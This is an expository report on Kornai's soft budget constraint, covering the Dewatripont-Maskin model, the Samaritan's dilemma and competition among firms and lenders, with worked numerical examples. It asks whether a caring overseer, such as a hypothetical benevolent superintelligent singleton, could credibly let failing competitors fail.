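# Soft budget constraints and whether a benevolent overseer can let competitors fail

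## What a soft budget constraint is and what it has to do with superintelligence

In economics, an organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects somebody else to cover its losses and acts accordingly. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term in the 1970s to describe the state-owned firms of socialist Hungary. Economists have since found soft budget constraints in banks, hospitals and local governments, in both rich and poor market economies.

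Hungary's 1968 reform abolished most compulsory output targets and made profit the goal of state firms instead. Kornai noticed that when a firm lost money, the state covered the loss, year after year, and the firm carried on. In *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, a 2014 survey of the idea, he traced the whole line of research back to this observation, which he first presented in lectures in Stockholm in 1976. Firms did occasionally close, at a rate of about 26 a year between 1976 and 1982 according to Kornai's *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System*, but many of them closed for reasons other than money.

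### Hard and soft constraints

In a textbook, a budget constraint is a line of arithmetic. A household with income R buys a quantity Qx of one good at price Px and a quantity Qy of another at price Py, and its plans must satisfy

Px·Qx + Py·Qy = R.

Economists disagree about what kind of claim the budget constraint is. According to Vahabi's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2001), the American economist Robert Clower treated it as a postulate of rational planning, that nobody sensible plans to spend money they do not expect to have. Kornai treated it as an empirical fact about behaviour, which holds under some institutions and fails under others. For example, a state firm in Budapest could plan to spend more than it would ever earn and still carry out the plan.

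We can picture softness as an extra term on the right-hand side of the budget constraint, so that the organisation plans on its income plus whatever it expects somebody else to pay. A director who overspends need not be foolish or careless, because counting on that money is good planning if it will come.

A competitor is an organisation that has its own budget and can fail, such as a firm, a bank or a hospital. The overseer is the body able to rescue it, such as a ministry or a central bank. The economic literature calls the overseer the "supporting organisation". A competitor has a hard budget constraint if it must shrink or close when it cannot cover its costs, and a soft one if it expects the overseer to rescue it.

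Kornai (1998), in *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory*, located the problem mainly in relations between superiors and subordinates, rather than between buyers and sellers in a market. He also called the analysis a theory of exit, meaning a theory of how organisations do or do not come to an end.

### Softness is an expectation

A budget constraint is soft when the decision-maker believes that help will come. *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* (Kornai, 2009) calls this softness "a mental phenomenon". People often use "soft budget constraint" to mean a bailout, a usage Kornai spent decades correcting. If a government rescues a firm once, to everyone's surprise, the firm's constraint was hard before the rescue, because its earlier decisions didn't depend on expecting help. A director who wrongly counts on help also has a soft constraint,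 until the help fails to arrive.

Organisations come to expect rescue mostly by watching an overseer regularly save others in trouble, and each rescue strengthens that expectation. Kornai allowed for other grounds as well. A monopolist may expect to be saved because it believes nobody can do without its services, and a well-connected director may expect help from the right people.

Budget constraints can be soft to different degrees. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, tied softness to a subjective probability. The more likely an organisation thinks it is that outside help will cover its excess spending, the softer its constraint. Few organisations anywhere would put that probability at exactly 0 or 1. Kornai observed that even in a mature market economy, the state stands ready to absorb a sizeable part of the losses in a few privileged sectors, including banking.

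Hungary's public hospitals suggest how bailouts and the expectation of them might reinforce each other. The state cleared hospital debts in two large operations, for 38 institutions in 1996 and 30 in 2002, and 16 received money both times. Kornai counted a hospital as in trouble if its overdue debts to suppliers exceeded 3 percent of its annual spending. By that measure, the share in trouble fell from 22 percent at the end of 2001 to 9 percent at the end of 2003, then climbed to 40 percent by 2006. He also followed 42 hospitals that were in trouble in the middle of 2002. None closed or merged until 2007, when five did.

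Kornai thought overspending picked up again because the hospitals had learned that somebody would pay. The figures are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it, because Hungary also began to limit hospital spending more strictly in 2004, and a hospital on a tighter allowance can run up debts without expecting a rescue. This problem recurs throughout the subject, because researchers have records of rescues but must infer expectations from behaviour.

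### How overseers rescue

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003), the standard survey of the field, sorts the means of rescue into fiscal help, credit and indirect support. Fiscal help covers subsidies, tax relief and permission to pay taxes late. Credit covers new loans to borrowers that ordinary lenders would refuse, and easier terms on old loans. Indirect support works through the market, as when a government puts a tariff on a rival's goods or restricts entry to the industry. Where the state controls prices, it can also raise them, so that customers pay for the rescue without a vote on a subsidy.

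Some of those who keep a failing firm afloat do so involuntarily. Vahabi reports that Kornai's list of the ways firms were kept afloat in the post-socialist economies of the 1990s included unpaid bills between firms and unpaid wages. A firm that stops paying its suppliers and workers has in effect borrowed from them, and it can keep doing so for as long as the courts tolerate it. A government that cuts subsidies may therefore do very little to harden firms' budget constraints, because suppliers and workers can end up covering the losses instead.

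### Why overseers rescue

Kornai did not think it enough to say that the rescuer maximises its utility, which he called an empty statement. Maskin and colleagues distinguished six motives:

1. Recovering past investment. A bank that has lent a firm ten million may get more of it back by lending another two than by closing the firm now. The first ten million is gone either way, so only the return on the next two counts.
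2. Paternalism. The overseer feels responsible for the competitor, roughly as a parent does for a grown child in debt.
3. Political gain. Closures cost votes and rescues win them, and a politician who saves a factory acquires grateful clients.
4. The overseer's own reputation. The officials who approved a project, or who were supposed to supervise it, look incompetent if it collapses.
5. Spillovers. A firm that cannot pay its suppliers may drag them down as well, and the failure of one large bank can endanger others.
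6. Corruption. The competitor pays somebody for the rescue.

Several of these motives can operate at once, or one after another over the life of the same firm. Political gain and corruption are vices of the overseer, which better officials or laws might cure. Paternalism and the fear of spillovers are motives one would hope to find in a government that cares about its citizens, but they also produce soft budget constraints. The first motive requires only that the overseer recalculate costs and benefits after the money has been spent, whether its intentions are good or bad. Economists have built their main formal model of soft budget constraints on this motive.

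Kornai gave paternalism a central place in explaining the original Hungarian problem, but *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* (2021) instead blames "material balances", the method socialist planners used to allocate goods. Planners drew up a ledger for each important product, with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. If they closed a loss-making steelworks, the ledger for steel would no longer balance, and neither would the plans of every factory that was due to receive the steel. On this account, planners would have kept the steelworks open even if they had no paternal feeling for it.

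The disagreement matters beyond Hungary because it affects whether an overseer can avoid soft budget constraints by leaving allocation to markets. If central allocation caused them, it can. If paternalism caused them, it may not be able to, because it would still care about the competitors and have the power to save them. Both explanations could be true of the same economy, and they predict much the same thing for a Hungarian steelworks in 1975.

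### What the term leaves out

Maskin and colleagues don't count commercial insurance as a soft budget constraint, although a fire insurer also covers other people's losses and Kornai himself described the socialist state and its firms as parties to an unwritten insurance contract with full cover. An insurer sells its help in advance for a premium, under a contract that names the events that trigger payment, and it intends from the start to honour that contract. The typical overseer has promised no help, and has often promised not to help. It pays because, once a competitor is about to fail, it would rather pay than let that happen.

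They also reserve the term for organisations, so a person living on welfare payments does not have a soft budget constraint, however reliable the payments are. This is only a convention, since Kornai's own survey counts households among those who can come to expect rescue, and the same logic applies to them. But the convention is useful because it separates supporting people from preserving the organisations they work for. A government can, for example, pay every dismissed worker a generous benefit and still close the factory.

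### What softness does to behaviour

The most familiar effect is moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking less care because somebody else bears part of the loss. Improvement is hard work, so a director whose firm will survive without it has little reason to cut costs and no pressing reason to adopt a new product or method.

A soft budget constraint also makes firms less responsive to prices. When steel becomes more expensive, a firm on a hard budget buys less of it or looks for a substitute, but a firm that expects the overseer to cover the bill can go on ordering as before. In an appreciation of Kornai that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that state firms that would never shut down kept raising their demand for inputs and barely reacted to price, which caused general shortage. Kornai's best-known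 book, *Economics of Shortage* (1980), starts from this mechanism to explain how socialist economies worked in practice.

Excess demand can arise even when managers aren't greedy. In his 2014 survey, Kornai described a drive to expand that he found in nearly every kind of organisation. Hospitals want better equipment and more beds, fire brigades want better engines, and armies want more aircraft, mostly because the people in charge believe in their work. This drive comes from within the organisation and is restrained from outside, by a cautious bank or a strict law. Without that restraint, spending grows until it meets another limit. Kornai's hospital study makes the same point about patients, who reasonably want more of the doctor's time and newer drugs, though providing them is nearly always expensive.

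A soft budget constraint also changes whom a firm's director tries to please. When the firm's survival depends on a ministry rather than on customers, the director may gain more from lobbying the ministry than from improving the product. Economists call this rent seeking, which means spending effort to obtain a transfer instead of producing something. Kornai held that soft budget constraints usually involve rent seeking, though plenty of rent seeking happens without them.

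Vahabi raises two doubts about this list of harms. First, Kornai measured the waste of soft constraints against a hard constraint that he identified with an ideal competitive market, and no actual economy meets that standard. Second, one branch of contract theory finds that a soft constraint can be an efficient way to develop new things, which is evidence against the claim that softness stifles innovation. A soft constraint might help because a research project may lose money for years before anyone can tell whether it is any good, and a backer who stops at the first loss will never find out. So the prospect of failure also has drawbacks. But Kornai's argument does support the claim that removing this prospect altogether changes how organisations behave, as well as how long they last.

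### Rivalry under a single overseer

Most overseers in this literature are limited. A ministry runs short of money, a central bank answers to a legislature, and a government that props up too many failures may lose ground to its neighbours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes an overseer without such limits. It defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at practically every intellectual task.

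A singleton need not run everything itself. Bostrom supposed that it might contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He thought its main advantage was the power to stop destructive kinds of rivalry, such as arms races and a scramble to colonise space. But he also saw that rivalry can correct mistakes. In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind the others, lose people to them, and eventually copy them or give way to them. A bad singleton would have no rivals to copy or give way to. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies to reduce this danger.

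Suppose a singleton permits rivalry for its benefits but forbids the forms that do serious damage. Firms compete for customers, and communities try out different ways of living and compete for members. Suppose also that the singleton cares about everyone in its domain and can rescue any competitor that gets into trouble. Bostrom's stagnating state faced pressure because nobody stood above it to cover its losses, whereas every competitor inside the singleton knows that the singleton can cover theirs.

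Losing might no longer matter under a singleton, even if it announced that it would let failing competitors fail. The firm directors Kornai described heard similar announcements, and they judged them by what had happened to the last firm in trouble.

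## Economic theory: why an overseer that cares rescues losers it meant to let fail

An overseer that announces an end to rescues is making a threat, which deters only people who expect the overseer to carry it out. Game theorists test a threat by working backwards, starting just after a competitor has failed and asking what the overseer would then prefer to do. Managers can reason the same way from the start, so if the overseer would prefer to pay for a rescue, its announcement won't change their behavior. Economists call this a commitment problem, which arises when someone can't make others believe a threat or promise because they will prefer to break it when the time comes.

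### A manager who can count on a second payment

Schaffer (1989), in *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, set out an early game of this kind, with one overseer and one firm. The manager moves first and either works hard or shirks. If the manager works hard, the firm covers its costs. If the manager shirks, the overseer must decide whether to put in more money, without which the firm will yield nothing.

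In an invented example, the overseer gets 10 if the manager works hard. If the manager shirks, a rescue costs 4 and saves output worth 7, which leaves the overseer with 3, while a refusal leaves nothing. The manager's first choice is to shirk and be rescued, the second is to work hard, and the last is to shirk and see the firm close. Once the manager has shirked, the overseer rescues the firm because 3 is better than 0. The manager foresees this and shirks, so the overseer ends up with 3. If the manager had expected a refusal, he or she would have worked hard, and the overseer would have received 10 without having to refuse a rescue.

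The overseer in this game already knows the manager is shirking and still prefers a payoff of 3 to 0, so closer surveillance would not help by itself. The result is the same whether the 3 is profit for a greedy overseer or hospital treatment for the citizens of a kind one.

That generality is also a weakness, because a private owner in the same position would also pay. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, pointed out that the early models of central planning, including Schaffer's, did not explain why commitment should be harder in a centralised economy than in a decentralised one. They credited Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin with an answer, which compares one lender with several. The part about a single lender already covers most of the problems a caring overseer faces.

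### Projects worth finishing but not worth starting

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a project whose manager knows from the outset whether it is good or poor. The funder finds out only after spending money on it. Because that money is already spent, the funder then weighs only the remaining costs against the expected returns when deciding whether to continue.

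Most earlier explanations of soft budget constraints were political. Dewatripont and Maskin did not deny these, but found that the wish to recover past investment is enough by itself to make a budget constraint soft. In their framework softness is "normal", and the puzzle is how any budget constraint becomes hard.

Kornai, Maskin and Roland restated the model in their 2003 survey, adding effects on third parties. It runs as follows:

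1. A manager who knows the quality of a project decides whether to ask for money.
2. The overseer, who knows only what share of all projects are good, pays a set-up cost of 1.
3. A good project finishes and pays off. A poor one has produced nothing yet, and the overseer now learns that it is poor.
4. The overseer either pays another 1 to finish the poor project or liquidates it, meaning that it closes the project and releases what it used.

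Three quantities describe each outcome. R is the money returned to the overseer. B is the manager's private benefit, which might be prestige, experience, perks or money diverted from the project. E is the effect on everyone else, such as workers keeping their jobs. The subscript g marks a good project, p marks a poor project that the overseer has paid to finish, and L marks a poor project after liquidation. The overseer sets the terms of the loan and can claim all of R, so the manager gets only B.

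An overseer that adds up everybody's gains and losses will rescue a poor project if

Rp + Bp + Ep − 1 > RL + BL.

The left side is the value of finishing the project, less the 1 that finishing it costs. The right side is the value of closing it. The set-up cost appears on neither side because the overseer cannot get it back by choosing differently. It does count before the project begins, when both payments still lie ahead. Starting a poor project that one will later finish is a waste if

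Rp + Bp + Ep < 2.

Both inequalities hold whenever the total value of the finished project lies between 1 + RL + BL and 2. The width of this range equals the part of the set-up cost that liquidation fails to recover. If liquidation recovered the whole set-up cost, the range would vanish, and any project worth finishing would also have been worth starting. The risk of rescuing a project that should not have been started is therefore greater for a half-dug tunnel than for a fleet of lorries, which can be resold.

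The threat of closure disciplines a manager only if the manager would lose from closure and gain from a rescue (BL < 0 < Bp). A manager may well lose from closure after months of unrewarded effort. If BL were positive, managers with poor projects would come forward even if they were certain of closure. If Bp were negative, they would stay away under any policy. Dewatripont and Maskin concentrated on the case in between, where the manager's decision depends on what the overseer will do.

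Writing "no second payment" into the original contract would not prevent a rescue in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, because they assumed that the two parties can renegotiate whatever they signed. When the project turns out to be poor, both the manager and the overseer prefer a rescue, so neither insists on the clause.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60 percent of projects are good and 40 percent are poor, with the following invented values:

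| | Good project | Poor project after a rescue | Poor project after liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money returned (R) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Manager's benefit (B) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Effect on others (E) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Overseer's spending | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total surplus | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Once a poor project has begun, a caring overseer gains 0.5 from finishing it (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 1) and only 0.1 from closing it (0.2 − 0.1), so it funds the project. This is sensible because it cuts the total loss from 0.9 to 0.5. A lender interested only in profit would close the project, because it would lose 0.2 by finishing (0.8 − 1) and receive 0.2 by closing.

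Managers know which kind of funder they face. With the profit-seeking lender, a manager with a poor project expects a payoff of −0.1 and doesn't apply. Only good projects go ahead, and the expected surplus per project in the whole pool is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. With the caring overseer, the same manager expects a payoff of 0.3 and applies, which lowers the surplus to 0.72 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52. The profit-seeking lender therefore produces more welfare even though it ignores welfare, and it doesn't have to close any projects.

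The overseer's finances suffer more than the total does. The profit-seeking lender makes 0.6 per project drawn, while the caring overseer makes only 0.12 because it loses 1.2 on every poor project it finishes. If fewer than about 29 percent of projects were good, the expected surplus from funding a project of unknown quality would be negative. A caring overseer that foresaw its own rescues would then do best to fund nothing, so the good projects would never start.

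A small chance that the overseer will refuse a rescue does little to deter poor projects. If q is the chance of a rescue, a manager with a poor project expects 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive whenever q exceeds 25 percent. An overseer that closed seven in ten failing projects (q = 30 percent) would therefore still attract every poor project. It would also do worse than one that rescued them all, with an expected surplus of about 0.41 per project, because it would bear the losses from closing projects without deterring any. In this example, closing many failing projects but too few to deter managers is the worst policy, though an overseer that gradually reduced rescues would probably have to pass through that stage.

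### Caring overseers and profit-seeking lenders

The single lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's main model maximises profit. They also considered a lender that maximises social surplus, as economists had often assumed a central planner would, and concluded that this would "only aggravate the inefficiency of centralization". A lender that counts the manager's benefit from finishing a project will refinance projects that a profit-seeker would drop.

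In the worked example, the extra softness comes from what the overseer counts besides money. On money alone, closing the poor project beats finishing it by 0.4. A rescue is also worth 0.4 to the manager, who gains 0.3 instead of losing 0.1, and another 0.4 to others. Counting only one of these benefits would leave the overseer indifferent, while counting both makes a rescue better by 0.4.

The threat of closure deters managers because closure hurts them, but a caring overseer counts that hurt as a reason not to close. Making failure more painful would deter more managers if they believed the threat, but it would also make the overseer more reluctant to carry it out. A profit-seeking lender doesn't have this problem because it doesn't consider the managers' pain when deciding whether to close.

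Maskin and Xu extended the remark from managers to employment by replacing the lender's profit with a measure of social welfare that could include jobs, the manager's interests and the welfare of the rest of society. They observed that this makes the incentive to refinance even stronger. They concluded that market socialism, a 1930s proposal associated with the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner in which state-owned firms would respond to prices, will not work because the state would remain the only source of finance and could not keep itself from intervening after the fact. The model does support the claim that price signals alone won't harden a budget constraint. But it contains only one project, one funder and no rival firms, so it is weak evidence of how well a whole market socialist economy would perform.

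A caring overseer is not always softer than a profit-seeking one. Suppose finishing a poor project would return 1.25 in money and give its manager 0.3, but would also poison a river, so that E is −0.5. A profit-seeking lender would finish the project, because it nets 0.25 from finishing and 0.2 from closing. A caring overseer would close it, because once the effects on the manager and the river are counted, finishing is worth 0.05 and closing is worth 0.1. The argument that caring leads to more rescues therefore assumes that a project's survival is good, on balance, for the people whose gains and losses the lender ignores. This is usually plausible for failing firms whose workers are worried.

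Kornai, Maskin and Roland concluded that paternalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a soft budget constraint. The worked example shows why it is not sufficient. If finishing the project returned 0.3 in money instead of 0.8, a rescue would be worth 0 on the full count and closure would be worth 0.1, so even an overseer that cared deeply about the manager would close the project.

The source of a poor project's return shows why paternalism is not necessary. In Dewatripont and Maskin's original version, a finished poor project pays either a fixed sum V or nothing, and the lender can raise the chance of success, a, by supervising the manager at a cost of c(a). The lender supervises until a little more would cost as much as it adds, which happens when V = c′(a). The project's expected return after supervision costs is then Rp = aV − c(a).

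The return of 0.8 in the example would fit a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and costs 1.25a² to supervise. The lender then aims for an 80 percent chance of success, which is worth 1.6 and costs 0.8. If the lender gets better at supervising and the cost falls to 0.75a², its best choice is to make success certain, and Rp rises to 1.25. A lender that cares only about money will now rescue the project, because it gets 0.25 instead of 0.2. But the project was still not worth starting, since its total value is 1.95 and it costs 2.

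So skill at turning failures around can soften a budget constraint even when the overseer isn't benevolent, but only up to a point. If supervision became a little cheaper again, the total would pass 2, and the project would be worth starting after all. An extremely capable overseer might therefore have fewer poor projects to deal with, but it would find those just below that threshold the most worth saving.

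### Other routes to the same rescue

*Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin 1996) compares this model with several others that trace the problem to different causes. Maskin wanted an explanation that did not depend on ideology, though the commitment of Eastern Europe's socialist states to full employment and an egalitarian society made it an obvious candidate. He cited Marx's view that ideology only reflects the underlying economic structure.

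In one model, by Ilya Segal, a monopolist deliberately keeps itself unprofitable. Suppose an investment that costs nothing would give the monopolist a profit of 2, and that without it the monopolist would lose 1 by operating. Society would still gain 8 from continued production, so a government that maximises social surplus would pay up to 8 to keep the plant open. If the monopolist can bargain for half of that, it receives 4 and ends up with 3, which is more than it would earn by investing. The strategy is profitable because the government cares about the public, since a government indifferent to the lost production would have no reason to pay.

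In a model by David Li, a bank behaves like a caring overseer even though it doesn't care about the manager whose project it funds. Li supposed that under socialism the bank and the manager jointly own the project's capital, and that a rescue goes ahead if either of them wants it. A bank that wants to close the project must then pay the manager to agree, and it will do so only if closing saves more than the manager would lose. The bank therefore takes the manager's losses into account as if it cared about them. On this account, giving competitors a say over their own closure would make an overseer more likely to rescue them, even if it didn't care about them.

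Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny left out the commitment problem. In their model, a government wants something besides profit, such as employment, and pays a manager to provide it, a payment it would have been willing to plan in advance. Maskin noted that if the government's other aim were a good measure of what consumers gain, central control could be more efficient. A subsidy that keeps an unprofitable bus route running, for example, may be well worth its cost to the passengers, and an overseer would then be wrong to refuse it on principle. The Dewatripont-Maskin model is an argument only against rescuing projects that, counting everybody's interests, should never have started.

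### An overseer that never runs out of money

A funder can refinance a project only if it has the second unit of money. Dewatripont and Maskin argued that this depends on a lender's liquidity, meaning how much of its capital it can still lend, rather than its size. A huge bank with all its capital tied up elsewhere may be unable to rescue anybody. They described the centre in a planned economy as "too liquid" because it can print money to refinance projects.

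Scarcity can lead even an overseer that cares to let a project fail. Suppose the overseer in the worked example has one unit of money left and knows of another project that is good and needs funding. If it rescues the poor project, it gets 0.5. If it closes the poor project and funds the good one, it gets 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. It will therefore close the poor project even if it has no reputation for toughness, and managers who know how little money it has will expect this. If the overseer has a second unit, it will fund the good project and rescue the poor one, because the total of 1.7 is more than it would get by letting the poor one close.

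Printing money does not create steel or skilled labour. A state that prints money to save a shipyard draws welders away from other work, and if it counted what those welders would have produced, the rescue would cost more than the money spent. A single overseer with plenty of cash can easily miss this lost output, because the loss falls on projects that never applied or that could not find workers. In the model the issue doesn't arise, since the central lender has enough capital for everybody. Bostrom's singleton, which could tax its whole domain, would also be liquid in this sense, but whether it would run short of real resources would depend on how much its economy could produce.

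Dewatripont and Maskin used the same idea to explain why dispersed lenders, each with too little capital to pay twice, can impose discipline that a single lender cannot.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Dewatripont and Maskin's lender carries out a rescue because it has already spent money. Economists of charity and the family have found a similar problem where nobody has spent anything yet, because one person cares about another. James Buchanan named it in a 1975 essay, *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, after the biblical traveller who stops to help an injured stranger. He traced several social problems to modern compassion.

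Buchanan distinguished an active dilemma from a passive one. In the active dilemma, the Samaritan does best by helping whether or not the recipient works, and a recipient who knows this may as well not work. In the passive dilemma, the Samaritan would rather not help a recipient who works but will help one who doesn't, so the recipient can get help by not working. Both recipients are in much the same position as Schaffer's manager.

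Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, analysed two parties who interact over time and have "overlapping" concerns, such as a concern for each other's welfare. They showed that one party may free ride on the other and leave both with a socially inefficient result. The parties could be two individuals, a welfare office and its client, or two units of one organisation. Lindbeck and Weibull interpreted the last case as an instance of Kornai's soft budget constraint.

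The following example, made up for this report, shows how concern alone can cause waste. A recipient has 10 to spend over two years and would like to spread its spending evenly. (Its satisfaction from each year's spending is the logarithm of that spending.) A donor has 10 in the second year, cares about the recipient as much as about itself, and will split whatever the two of them have then equally. If the recipient saves 1, its own second-year spending rises by only a half, because the donor gives a half less. The recipient therefore spends all 10 in the first year and receives 5 from the donor in the second.

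If the donor fixed its gift at 5 in advance, the recipient would be better off and the donor no worse off. The recipient would have a total of 15 and would spend 7.5 each year, which is better than 10 followed by 5, and the donor would still keep 5. But the recipient would then enter the second year with 2.5 saved, and the donor, comparing what each of them had, would want to give only 3.75. Oddly, the donor's problem is that it cannot commit to giving the full 5 to a recipient who has saved.

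An overseer of competitors therefore does harm even if it never rescues a wasteful project, simply by giving more to those in greater need. A caring ministry gives less to a hospital that has saved for a new roof than to one that has not. Both hospitals can predict this, so they have less reason to save.

In an example like this one, altruism is enough to produce the dilemma. But *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about why his Samaritan helps. When the paper adds altruism to his original game, altruism alone does not account for the different versions of the dilemma. The Samaritan must also dislike helping somebody who does not reciprocate. The two findings are compatible because the example shows wasted resources, while the paper's result concerns when a Samaritan feels trapped. A perfectly forgiving overseer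 might cause a great deal of waste without experiencing it as a dilemma.

In the same paper's model, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show what Buchanan called "strategic courage", which means accepting the pain of refusing help now to change how people behave later. Buchanan thought Samaritans could escape their dilemma by showing this courage. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) discusses his own suggestions, which included an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that keep the Samaritan from becoming personally involved.

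By contrast, the economist Gary Becker's well-known "rotten-kid theorem" holds that one altruistic member of a family can lead selfish members to act efficiently from the family's point of view. For example, a selfish child might be able to gain 5 by an act that costs the parent 10. If the parent shares out the family's money afterwards, the child will see that the act leaves less to share and won't do it. *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) extends Becker's one-period model to two periods and finds that the parent's altruism can then cause inefficiency, because the child may spend too much early on to draw larger transfers later.

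The order of moves matters a good deal. Dijkstra's *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (2006) compares the Samaritan's dilemma, where the altruist can reach its best outcome only if the selfish parties act after it does, with the rotten-kid theorem, where it can do so only if they act first. Alger and Weibull's *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* examines several standard games and finds that altruism improves the outcome in some and worsens it in others.

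A failing competitor seems closer to Buchanan's case than to Becker's. Becker's rotten child behaves well because the gain from misbehaving is money, which the parent can see and offset. A manager with a poor project gains prestige, perks or an easier life, and in Dewatripont and Maskin's model the lender can't observe these or take them back. If an overseer could do both, it might complete the project and still leave the manager no better off for having started it. Managers with poor projects would then have no reason to come forward.

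### Where the models would fail

The Dewatripont-Maskin result depends heavily on several of the model's assumptions, and some of them might not hold for an unusually capable overseer. The first is that the overseer cannot recognise a poor project in advance. If it could, it would not start one, and would never have to decide whether to finish it. This would solve the problem of hidden quality but not the problem in Schaffer's game, where the overseer already knows everything it needs to know and is still tempted to pay once a manager has shirked.

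The model also ties the manager's fate to the project's, though an overseer might prefer to save a factory and punish the manager who ruined it. Dewatripont and Maskin considered legal sanctions, including prison, but argued that such threats may not be very credible if the project needs the same manager to complete it. That is a fair reply for a specialised research project run by the only person who understands it, but a weaker one for a chain of supermarkets, where the overseer could replace the manager.

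Dewatripont and Maskin raised another complication in a footnote. After signing the contract but before spending the money, the lender could offer the manager a fee to return the capital unused. In their version, only managers with poor projects would accept a suitable fee, because those with good projects would gain more by carrying on. To rule this out, they assumed that there are also "dreadful" projects, which nobody would refinance but whose managers profit from even one period of funding. A lender known to pay such fees would attract these managers. In the worked example, the fee fails even without dreadful projects, because it would have to exceed 0.3 to tempt the manager of a poor project, and the manager of a good one, who gets only 0.2 from running it, would take it too.

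The result also depends on what happens to people after a closure. If the workers in the example could move to equally good jobs elsewhere, the benefit to others from keeping the project alive would fall from 0.4 to zero, and the caring overseer would become indifferent between rescue and closure. Cushioning the manager as well is riskier. If closure left the manager with a gain of 0.1 instead of a loss of 0.1, the overseer would be less reluctant to close the project, but managers with poor projects would apply even if they expected closure. To keep deterring them, the overseer has to treat staff more generously than the managers who start the projects.

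The tests for rescue and waste are also open to dispute because they give a benefit to the manager the same weight as an equal benefit to anyone else. Dewatripont and Maskin warned that this measure is not clearly the right one, since the lender cannot make the manager hand over private benefits to cover the lender's losses. If a poor project passes the test only because its manager enjoys running it, whether it is desirable depends on how much weight the overseer gives that manager compared with the people who pay.

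The largest assumption is that the overseer cannot commit to refusing rescues. Maskin acknowledged that a central bank with a reputation for toughness might keep poor projects away, and that the models assume reputation and other commitment devices fail. The result appears to depend heavily on this assumption. In the worked example, refusing a rescue immediately lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.4, while keeping poor projects away raises it by 0.2 on every later project drawn. If a single refusal convinced every future manager, the gains would make up for the loss after two projects.

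## Economic theory: what becomes of rivalry when one rescuer stands behind every competitor

If a town has only one bakery, the council may pay to keep it open. If it has five and one fails, people can buy their bread from the others, so the council has less reason to step in. More competitors might therefore restore the discipline that a caring overseer removes. In some economic models they do, but in others the competitors arrange to fail together, and the overseer rescues them all.

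### When rivals make a rescue less valuable

*Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint* (Segal 1998) models a monopolist that could earn 2 by investing but ends up with 3 by staying unprofitable and collecting a subsidy. Segal found that the resulting welfare loss can be many times the ordinary loss from monopoly pricing, and that a price ceiling, a common remedy for monopoly, can soften the budget constraint further. This could happen because the ceiling lowers the profit from investing, which makes the subsidy more attractive.

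Now suppose a second firm could do the same work, and the government needs only one of them. If neither invests, the government subsidises one, so each has an even chance of getting 3. That averages 1.5, less than the 2 a firm can earn for certain by investing. At least one firm therefore invests, and the government has no reason to subsidise the other.

Maskin gave a more general version, in which many firms could invest and society needs only some of them to. With the payoffs above, a firm does better to wait for a subsidy only if its chance of getting one exceeds two-thirds. If society needs six firms out of ten and nobody invests, each has a 60 percent chance of a subsidy, so it would do better to invest. If society needs eight, the chance is 80 percent, and all ten can wait for the government to pay.

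So rivals restore discipline only if the overseer can do without quite a few of them. Keeping that many spare firms is itself wasteful. Segal claimed only that competition can harden budget constraints where free entry brings in more firms than society needs.

The argument also works best for a government that wants the bread and doesn't mind which baker makes it. An overseer that cares about the baker still has a reason to rescue him when four other bakeries can supply the bread. In the last section's worked example, a rescue was worth 0.4 to the manager and 0.4 to other people, and it cost 0.4 in money. Even if rivals could replace everything other people would lose from a closure, the manager's 0.4 would still equal the cost of the rescue, so the overseer would be indifferent between rescue and closure.

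### When newcomers compete for the money

Rivals can also compete for the overseer's funds. Maskin and Xu describe a 1998 model by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland, in which a bank can spend the returns on its early loans either on new projects or on saving old ones. If the bank expects the new projects to be good enough, it lets the old ones close, even though finishing them would be profitable.

The worked example shows how many new projects must be good for the overseer to let an old one fail. Suppose the overseer has one unit of money left. It can finish a poor project, which is worth 0.5, or it can close the project, which is worth 0.1, and back a newcomer instead. Newcomers don't yet know the quality of their projects, so they all apply. A good project adds 1.2, while a poor one loses 0.9 because the overseer will have no money left to finish it. Backing a newcomer is therefore better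 if more than about 62 percent of new projects are good. The overseer rescues the old project if the share is 60 percent but closes it if the share is 70 percent, and a manager who foresees the closure will not start a poor project.

Maskin and Xu thought this might explain why soft budget constraints are less common in advanced market economies than in post-socialist ones, where people were still learning how to run businesses. But they also pointed out that soft budget constraints crowd out newcomers. Poor projects repay less, which leaves less money to lend, and rescuing them uses up part of what remains. An economy with few good newcomers may therefore rescue old firms and leave little money for new ones.

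As in the last section, this discipline disappears once the overseer can afford both projects.

### Why several lenders can refuse what one would pay for

Dewatripont and Maskin found another source of discipline in rivalry among lenders. If the original lender has only one unit of capital, a manager whose project turns out to be poor must get the second unit from an outside lender, who cannot see how carefully the original lender has supervised the project.

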